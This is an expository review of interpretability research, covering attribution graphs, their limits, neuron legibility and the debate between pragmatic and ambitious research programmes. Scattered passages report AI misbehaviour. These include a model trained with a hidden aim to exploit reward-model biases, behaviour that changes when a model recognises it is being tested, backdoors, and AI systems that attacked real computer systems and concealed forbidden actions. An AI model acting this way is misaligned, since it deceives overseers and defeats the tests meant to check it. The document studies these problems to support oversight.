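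For each prompt they study, the researchers then make a local version. They copy the attention patterns and rescaling factors from the original run, and add an error term wherever the features miss part of an MLP's output. The local version therefore reproduces the original run exactly on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence for the explanation.

With attention held fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network. An attribution graph displays these contributions. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the output logits, and the connection from node $s$ to node $t$ has the strength

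$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between the two. If a feature for Texas has an activity of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a feature for saying "Austin", it contributes 3 to that feature's input. A graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. By default, the researchers prune it to about a tenth of its nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent, and then group similar features by hand.

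### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The attribution graph contains two routes to this answer. In the first, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The second is a memorised link that connects Dallas directly to Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels and groups, then tested this account on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for saying a capital. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened those for saying a capital but hardly affected the Texas features. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

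The swap is good evidence for an intermediate step, because general disruption would not produce the capital of the specific state inserted. The suppression experiments are weaker evidence, because they set features to negative multiples of their original values, outside the features' normal range. Some other swaps needed stronger edits, especially when the inserted place was not a US state.

### Where the graphs fail

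Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so this figure is not an estimate of how much of Haiku's everyday behaviour they could explain. They call the published cases a biased sample, and say that even in these cases they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

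Error terms account for some of the failures. In one example, the model refused a prompt, written in deliberately garbled spelling, that asked for a password-stealing program. Nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms. An error term has no inputs in the graph and no interpretation, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features.

A more systematic gap is that the method copies attention patterns without explaining them, so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. When a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" the same way it continues "ABABA" with "B". The graph for this prompt links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but leaves out the match between the two "Aunts". On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B"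 to a feature for text following "(b)" but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

The graphs also normally show only active features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer about an unfamiliar person, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph omits them by default.

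Even a complete graph could describe the replacement model more accurately than it describes the original model. Ameisen and colleagues made the same edits in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an online post, shows one way this can happen. In a small artificial network with a known mechanism, the transcoder matched the network's behaviour but represented its chain of several steps as a sum of single steps.

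*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested circuit tracing on a known mechanism in GPT-2 small, with mixed results. It used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible ending is later than 11. Earlier researchers had found neurons that promote years later than the prompt's starting year. Goodfire found many features related to large numbers, but they behaved differently from those neurons. One influential feature promoted endings above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 even when the starting year ended in 90. The features might still produce the right comparison together, but a researcher who knew only the circuit-tracing graph would describe the parts of the mechanism differently from the earlier researchers.

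### Progress since March 2025

Researchers have since developed a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds them to attribution graphs. It is listed under July 2025 in Anthropic's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The study of wrong answers under suspected harm, described earlier, analysed attention in the same way and shows how much this can reveal about multiple-choice questions. The resulting account is not always simple. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) note in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that computation is often spread across many heads, so explaining one attention pattern can involve a large number of them.

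Circuit tracing now also works on models from more than one company. According to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, several groups have re-implemented the method, and one public library supports open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Other researchers can therefore check the graphs, though these models are much smaller than current leading ones.

### From a few explained cases to general opacity

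Someone can accept every result so far and still hold that language models are mostly opaque. The case for this view has five steps:

1. Each causal result holds within its scope.
2. The effects of separate states do not simply add up to the behaviour of the whole model.
3. Researchers study cases that their methods can handle.
4. The part of the computation that no explanation covers is large.
5. So the explained cases do not limit what the unexplained part might do.

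The conclusion concerns what researchers can infer at present. It does not imply that the rest of the computation is too complicated to understand.

There is good evidence that established effects often apply to a narrow range of cases. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, although each prompt activated some feature that promotes the word. So an explanation built from the features active on one prompt would not apply unchanged to the others. The swaps of unspoken concepts usually worked for countries but never for numbers.

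Effects don't add up when backup components take over from damaged ones, or when several routes lead to the same output. When Haiku is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it reaches "basketball" through features for Jordan and also through a general route that promotes sports. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel routes on almost every prompt.

Researchers say openly that they choose simple tasks, so their success rate on those tasks cannot be extended to a model's other behaviours. If 20 of a model's 100 behaviours are simple enough to explain, and researchers explain 18 of those 20, their success rate is 90%, but 82 behaviours remain unexplained.

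Most of the disagreement is likely to be about how much is unexplained and what it consists of. The errors in reconstructed activations give one indication, but they don't show how complicated the missing computation is. Studies of arithmetic, the weights of a tiny model and longer texts give more detail.

### Addition by many rough rules

Language models do not seem to follow the short, exact algorithm for two-digit addition. Nikankin and colleagues reported in 2024 that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules that each favour certain answers. Ameisen and colleagues found similar rules in Haiku when they examined its features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

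When the problem is 36 + 59, some features respond to the approximate size of the numbers and promote answers in roughly the right range. Others respond to a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9, and promote answers ending in 5. If the rough range is 88 to 97, 95 is the only number in it that ends in 5. Almost no feature represents the full answer until the last layers. In the smaller 18-layer model, 2,931 features were prominent on two-digit addition.

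These heuristics can be explained. The researchers could show how they connect to one another, and changing them had the expected effects. But explaining a behaviour that can be described in one line took a large graph, which suggests that the number of explained behaviours is a poor guide to how much work remains.

Addition is also unusually easy to check. The researchers first labelled the feature for 6 plus 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5, when they had looked only at example texts. They found the mistake because they could run every possible sum. Similar mistakes about refusal features would be much harder to find, since nobody can run every possible harmful request.

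### Weights that get in the way

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt. To describe how a model behaves on all prompts, researchers would like to read the weights between features directly, like the lines of a program. But many of these weights may serve no purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they turned to single-prompt graphs mainly to avoid this problem.

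The problem comes from superposition. In the simplest case, the direct weight from an input token $a$ to an output token $b$ is the product of two vectors:

$$w_{a \to b} = u_b \cdot e_a$$

Here $e_a$ is the vector that the model adds to the residual stream for $a$, and $u_b$ is the vector that turns the stream into a logit for $b$. With 4,096 tokens there are about 16.8 million such weights. If the vectors have 256 entries each, only about 2.1 million numbers determine all the weights. Training therefore cannot set each weight separately, and some weights will be large only because others are useful.

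In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found interference weights in a trained one-layer model. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", so someone reading the weights would take it for an important rule, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Other routes through the model nearly always outweigh this weight, and whenever it does affect the prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

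The researchers rewrote the whole model as direct weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which turned 2.9 million numbers into about 331 million. They then removed the weights with the least effect on the model's predictions. Removing 70 per cent raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, so the model gave the correct next token about 1 per cent less probability on a typical prediction. Removing 85 per cent raised the loss by about 0.07 nats and lowered that probability by about 7 per cent.

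Much of the apparent complexity is therefore unnecessary, but even the smaller version has about 50 million weights. In a random sample, 47.6 per cent of the weights improved the model's predictions on average, though many of these improvements could have been due to chance. By a more generous estimate, 2.4 per cent of the weights provide 90 per cent of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million weights for a one-layer model. Removing all the others together might also do more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

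Turner and colleagues attribute the length of the description more to the choice of units than to the model. The same computation can need many weights in one set of units and few in another, so grouping tokens by language or part of speech, for example, might give a much shorter description. Nobody has found such units for this model yet, so the result shows how far current features are from a readable program but doesn't rule one out.

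### Long answers

Each attribution graph explains the choice of one token, while an answer can contain thousands of tokens. Lindsey and colleagues say a trained researcher can usually get the overall picture of a graph in one to two hours. At one hour per graph, studying a 2,000-token answer would take more than a working year, even if every graph were readable.

Some internal states influence several words, as the planned rhyme "fight" did in the earlier couplet, so not every token needs a separate explanation. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they studied. In one poem, suppressing the features for a planned "rabbit" led Haiku to rewrite the line to end in "habit".

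This plan covers one line. In longer answers, early choices also affect later ones through the text the model has already written. A graph for a late token treats all the earlier text as given, so it may explain why the model wrote the next word of an argument but not why it was making that argument. Researchers could limit tracing to the decisive tokens, but they would first need a way to find them, and the published case studies do not show that the method works on longer answers.

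### Why finding nothing proves little

One successful swap is enough to show that a model has an internal state for Texas, but researchers can show that a model has no hidden aim only if they know their search would have found one. Evidence about Texas, refusal or desperation doesn't establish this, because a hidden aim could lie in the error terms, in attention patterns the method doesn't explain, or in features nobody has examined. It could also have a large effect while accounting for very little variance.

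Suppose the chance that a model has a hidden aim is $p$ before the search, and the search finds such an aim with probability $d$ if it exists. If the search never gives false alarms and finds nothing, the chance becomes

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

If $p$ is 10 per cent and $d$ is 25 per cent, the chance falls only from 10 per cent to 7.7 per cent. If $d$ is 95 per cent, it falls to about 0.6 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues similarly say that their own method has a significant chance of missing problems, so failing to find any would be only very modest evidence of safety.

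Researchers traced a hidden aim that developers had deliberately put into a model. The developers had trained it to give answers that fit the known biases of reward models, which score answers during training. One bias favoured chocolate in recipes, and when asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". Features for the biases were active in all its conversations as an assistant, and suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables".

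The case shows that a search can find such an aim, but it can't be used to estimate $d$ because the researchers knew what to look for. It also shows how an aim can become hard to see, since the connection from the bias features to "Chocolate" was weak and several stronger routes did not involve those features. Researchers could estimate $d$ by planting aims in many models and having other teams search without being told what to expect. Even then, aims that arise by accident might be harder to find than planted ones.

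### Replies to the argument

An explanation may apply to more behaviour than the cases studied, because models reuse parts. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for addition are also active in very different texts that require a sum, and that some features represent the same concept in several languages. Such shared features were more common in Haiku than in a smaller model. The researchers consider their measure of reuse a lower bound, since two features that look separate may belong to one mechanism.

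This is a good reason not to assume that every result applies only to the prompts researchers tested. But a shared feature can have different roles on different prompts. One of the Texas features in the Dallas example responds to Texas law and government, which hardly matters for naming the capital but could matter a lot on another prompt. So researchers can use shared features to guess where an explanation might carry over, but they still have to test whether it does.

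Automation could make more of this work feasible. AI systems already write descriptions of features, and they could also read graphs, propose mechanisms and run the tests. This would help most where the obstacle is labour, as with the thousands of graphs needed for a long answer. It would help less with error terms or interference weights, where researchers lack good units to describe. Gao and colleagues suspect that a shortage of such units is the main limit on automated interpretability. Automated researchers might find better units too, which is a reason to expect progress but does not increase how much behaviour is explained now.

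Many purposes don't require a full explanation of a model's behaviour. A developer who wants to correct one kind of wrong answer needs only an explanation that covers those answers. But claims about a model's safety concern everything the model might do in use. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. A narrow explanation can support a safety guarantee only if there is separate evidence that nothing outside its scope can cause the harm in question.

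### Models built to be explained

Ordinary models may be hard to explain because their weights are entangled, so researchers can try training models with fewer nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then looked for the smallest part of each model that could do each of 20 simple tasks with everything else fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

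One circuit that could be drawn in full closes a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network in total, so most of their connections have no part in this task.

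Researchers used a circuit for counting brackets to predict a model's errors. Whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two depends on the average of a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give only 0.05, the same as one bracket in 20 tokens. The model should therefore close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two. The complete model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than the circuit's accuracy on its own task, because the prediction was about new inputs and the whole model.

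Other circuits may be less faithful. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the main results but found that the search can produce circuits that were not really present in the original model. Some behaved very differently from the full model on inputs that differed only slightly from those used in the search. Drori therefore warns against judging methods only by circuit size and task performance.

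More recent studies suggest that sparse models can be readable beyond a few selected circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested a model trained on simple stories. In 14 of 15 further examples, at most 50 neurons, with a median of 12, reproduced the model's prediction almost completely. But each of these circuits, like an attribution graph, explains only one prediction.

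People can sometimes explain a computation in these sparse models down to its individual weights. But the explanations cover narrow tasks, and Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, which they chose because they looked simple. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

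To explain existing models, Gao and colleagues propose training a sparse model alongside the ordinary one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar edit for choosing between a colon and a new line had a weaker effect. Explaining all of a leading model's behaviour this way would be too expensive, so they suggest limiting the sparse model to a narrow but important area such as deception or refusal.

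## Whether understandable parts make a model understandable

Some researchers think ordinary language models already have readable parts, so nobody needs to train a special model to get them. Their evidence is mostly about neurons. Judging it requires distinguishing legible parts from explained behaviours. A part of a model is *legible* if a short description predicts when the part is active and what it does. A behaviour is *explained* if researchers can say which parts produced it and predict what would change it.

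Understanding each part of a model doesn't guarantee that we can explain its behaviour, because small errors in describing the parts can add up. Suppose that 1,000 neurons each add something between −1 and 1 to the logit for "Yes", and that these contributions mostly cancel, leaving a total of 0.3. A description that gives one neuron's contribution to within about 0.1 describes that neuron well. But 1,000 independent errors of that size typically add up to about 3, ten times the total, so we can't use the descriptions to predict whether the neurons together raise or lower the logit.

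### Neurons with one main job

Researchers turned from neurons to learned features because most neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata that Goodfire published in October 2026, argues that this view of neurons is wrong for modern models.

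His main estimate for language models concerns the "poles" of neurons in Qwen3-32B. In models of this type, a neuron's activation is the product of two readings of the residual stream $x$, and the neuron adds that multiple of a fixed vector $w$ back to the stream:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \text{contribution} = a\,w$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly 0, so the first factor works as a gate. When the gate is open, $a$ has the same sign as $u \cdot x$. For example, if $g \cdot x$ is 2, $a$ is about 5.3 when $u \cdot x$ is 3 and about −5.3 when $u \cdot x$ is −3. The neuron therefore has a positive pole, which adds $w$, and a negative pole, which subtracts it, and the two can respond to quite different texts.

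Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that another 7 per cent have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. He calls the audits behind these figures preliminary and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron is strongly active on texts about the Titanic and weakly active on texts about other voyages and steam engines, so including the weak activations would increase the number of jobs counted.

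He attributes many odd combinations to the way neurons grow during training. For example, one neuron responded first to "iy", then to "diy", and finally to the full phrase "do it yourself", in which "i" and "y" are never adjacent. This is plausible, but people are good at finding links between things they have seen together. A useful control would mix activating texts from two randomly chosen neurons and check how often raters still find a single job for the mixture. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researchers behind inneratom-ai (2026), describes a planned labelling study to test the 90 per cent estimate.

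Cammarata has better evidence on image models. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret. He retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. The tangled neurons in the original network were therefore not an unavoidable result of having too few neurons. The experiment did not test whether the same is true of language models.

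### Removing weak activations and simulating strong ones

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer's MLP in this mixture-of-experts model consists of many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. On every token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero. This raised the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, by 2.9 per cent. If the loss started at 2 nats, the model would give the correct next token about 6 per cent less probability on a typical prediction.

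The experiment shows that on a given token most of the experts' neurons have little effect on average prediction. Different neurons are weak on different tokens, so one could not remove the same 92 per cent of neurons for every token.

The test left intact one shared expert that is active on every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert in the count, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons under the original rule, not 7.8 per cent. When they ranked all the active neurons together, keeping 12 per cent was enough to stay within the same rise in loss. The result is less striking after this correction, but it still holds.

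Their other finding, which matters more for explanation, is that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number. They measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A particular behaviour may depend on far fewer neurons, and inneratom-ai credit researchers at Transluce, an AI research lab, with showing in 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both small and faithful. Still, 286,000 neuron descriptions for a single token, even if all were accurate, would be too many to use as an explanation.

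Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them. A judge model that saw only a neuron's description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. That is high for a description, but it could still produce many false positives, because most passages don't activate any given neuron. If a neuron is active in 1 per cent of passages and the judge is wrong 5 per cent of the time on both kinds of passage, only about 16 per cent of the passages it flags will activate the neuron.

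In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron, had the judge use the neuron's description to predict its activity on each token where it is strongly active, and replaced its activity with the predicted values. This undid 73 per cent of the damage that the best possible repair could undo. For example, if the ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible repair could undo 0.008 of that, this repair would undo about 0.006.

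These descriptions did much better than the ones Paulo and Belrose tried in Pythia 160M. However, Paulo and Belrose replaced thousands of features together, whereas the 73 per cent figure is for repairing the ablation of one neuron while the rest of the model keeps its real values. It doesn't show how well the model would work if descriptions replaced all its neurons.

The agents could also write texts that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions of what activates a neuron apply to new text, but it doesn't show what the neuron does once it is active.

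| Finding | What the researchers did | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| About 90% of poles have one main job | Judged what a neuron's activations have in common | Mainly reading |
| Weakest 92.2% of expert activations add 2.9% to the loss | Set the activations to zero | Intervention |
| Descriptions detect activity with 95% accuracy | Compared predictions with recorded activity | Reading |
| Descriptions recover 73% of restorable damage | Put predicted activity in place of an ablated neuron | Intervention |
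| New texts activate neurons more than a large corpus does | Changed the text and recorded the neuron | Intervention on the input only |

Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier components drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. They grouped a neuron's strong activations into modes, each with its own role in the computation. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that had nearly all the causal importance. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

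Neurons inside experts may be unusually easy to understand. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that they respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in ordinary MLPs do. This may be partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. Such sorting is what inneratom-ai found in two other models, though they have not yet checked the one Goodfire used. Cammarata reports roughly similar results for ordinary and mixture-of-experts models.

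### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron can seem to have unrelated functions only because researchers look at what activates it and not at what it contributes to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at both in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from a research fellowship at Anthropic. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a prompt about a password-cracking program and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper and the author is John, and in both cases the neuron contributes "John" to the output. An automated description of when the neuron is active does not mention the name.

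A neuron always adds or subtracts the same vector, so it can interfere with later layers if that vector carries two unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. They read the vectors with the Jacobian lens, so this figure depends on how well the lens works for individual neurons. They tested their hypotheses with interventions, switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers, and concluded that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

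Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, because the model recalls facts through several paths. Suppose three neurons each add 2 to the logit for "Paris", which is 3 higher than the next-highest logit. Removing one neuron leaves it 1 higher, so the model still answers "Paris", but removing two changes the answer. Each neuron could have a clear description even though none of them is necessary on its own. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be understandable.

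In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers tested neurons on safety tasks. They chose the neurons without further training, using the passages that activate them, their descriptions and their lens readouts. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors worked about as well for steering as directions from trained methods.

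Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that developers had deliberately trained into models, including backdoors, which only a certain trigger sets off. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in the retrained model with the same neuron before retraining. They then examined models that other developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking, and found that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. This practical use of legible neurons doesn't require explaining the whole model, although having the original model for comparison makes the search much easier.

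### From legible neurons to explained behaviour

The one-layer model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* shows that correctly describing what each part promotes most can still lead to a wrong prediction. The model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". Its output is the sum of three contributions. The direct route from the current token and its position gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention route to "ely", and the MLP to "ATION". "E" has the highest total because it is the only continuation that all three score fairly highly.

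In the same model, the individual weights into a feature for line breaks are easy to describe but give the wrong idea of what activates it. The largest positive weights come from token positions, which suggests that position determines when the feature is active. But position also affects the feature through attention, and the two effects nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant contribution.

Both problems arise in how parts combine, so interpretable neurons would not remove them. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) conjectures that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons, which would reconcile much of the evidence. She argues that compression is much more necessary in the stream, and that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. If she is right, researchers could find interpretable neurons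 throughout a model and still find misleading weights between them, because neurons in different layers are connected through the compressed stream.

In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger testingthewaters asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used, and points out that much of the original motivation for this research was to anticipate unexpected behaviour. An average over ordinary text can hide what happens in rare cases. If removing weak activations doubled the loss on one token in every 1,000, and those tokens were of average difficulty, the overall loss would rise by only 0.1 per cent, too little to notice within Goodfire's 2.9 per cent.

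The blogger proposes testing the descriptions on jailbreaks, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, developers' standing instructions, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt itself. A good explanation should predict what the model will do in such unfamiliar cases better than someone who has only read the prompt. This seems the right standard for saying that a behaviour has been explained. Tigges and colleagues partly meet it for single neurons by testing descriptions on newly written texts from outside the corpus, but predicting a neuron's activity is much easier than predicting a model's answer.

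### Pragmatic and ambitious research

The dispute affects what interpretability researchers should try to do. Some pursue the ambitious goal of a nearly complete account of a model's computation, ideally one that people can read like a computer program. Others take a pragmatic approach, starting from a safety problem and accepting partial understanding if it helps solve it.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a turn to pragmatic research in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025). The team said it was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own. Superposition, self-repair and the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders hindered that work. Most existing methods also worked poorly on the behaviours that now matter most, which involve large models, long written reasoning and many steps of tool use. The team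 wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility that very capable AI arrives within two to five.

Nanda and colleagues' leading example is a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent, because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction for recognising tests, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. They didn't need a full account of how the model recognises a test. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda and colleagues say a core difficulty is checking that such a change isn't a side effect of the edit, so this work still needs the same controls as other causal claims.

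They judge success by performance on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for the real goal. They regret spending much of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, because they could not tell how much a given improvement mattered. They learned more from testing on tasks. For instance, they had predicted that probes built on sparse features would generalize better to new kinds of data, but this proved mostly false. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) similarly proposes judging research by whether it enables concrete decisions outside interpretability.

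Proxy tasks can mislead too. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it openly plans to lie. Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

A year later, Anthropic's team reported a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly aimed to fully understand models' mechanisms, and that it now gives more weight to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He attributes the change more to urgency than to disappointment. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what drove those decisions. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving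 problems without writing out the steps.

Success for the team would mean catching misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words, finding its causes, and predicting how training will affect a model. The team also continues some basic research.

Supporters of ambitious research think that this gives up the largest possible gain. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* argues that full understanding could produce guarantees, such as certainty that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs, and raises the question of what comparable result partial methods could deliver. The argument is right that such guarantees would be valuable, but it doesn't show that anyone can obtain them. As the previous section showed, a guarantee also requires ruling out causes in the unexplained parts of the model.

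Others object to how the pragmatic programme chooses its problems. One commenter on the team's post argues that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replies that most progress is incremental and that incremental work can reduce risk substantially. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that methods that look inside a model have to compete with methods that don't and that need fewer resources, so the methods that survive are those that score best on the metric, not necessarily those that produce understanding.

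This last objection is strong against tasks such as detecting harmful text, where a trained classifier may perform best without explaining anything, but weaker against tasks that measure understanding directly. Nanda and colleagues recommend some of these, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model, or predicting which small change to a prompt will stop the model from deceiving. They still regard ambitious work as one bet among several, and want to judge it by its results on such tasks.

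Cammarata's essay gives ambitious researchers a new reason for optimism. If neurons are already clean, researchers can study a model directly, without first training an imperfect substitute for it, and can use AI agents to run experiments at very large scale. This would remove or reduce two of the obstacles that Nanda and colleagues listed, superposition and the errors of sparse autoencoders. It would not remove self-repair or, by itself, explain how a model reaches a decision over a long series of actions. A convincing result for the ambitious programme would be to use descriptions of neurons to predict an unexpected behaviour of a whole model before anyone had observed it, and then prevent that behaviour by changing the parts identified in the explanation.
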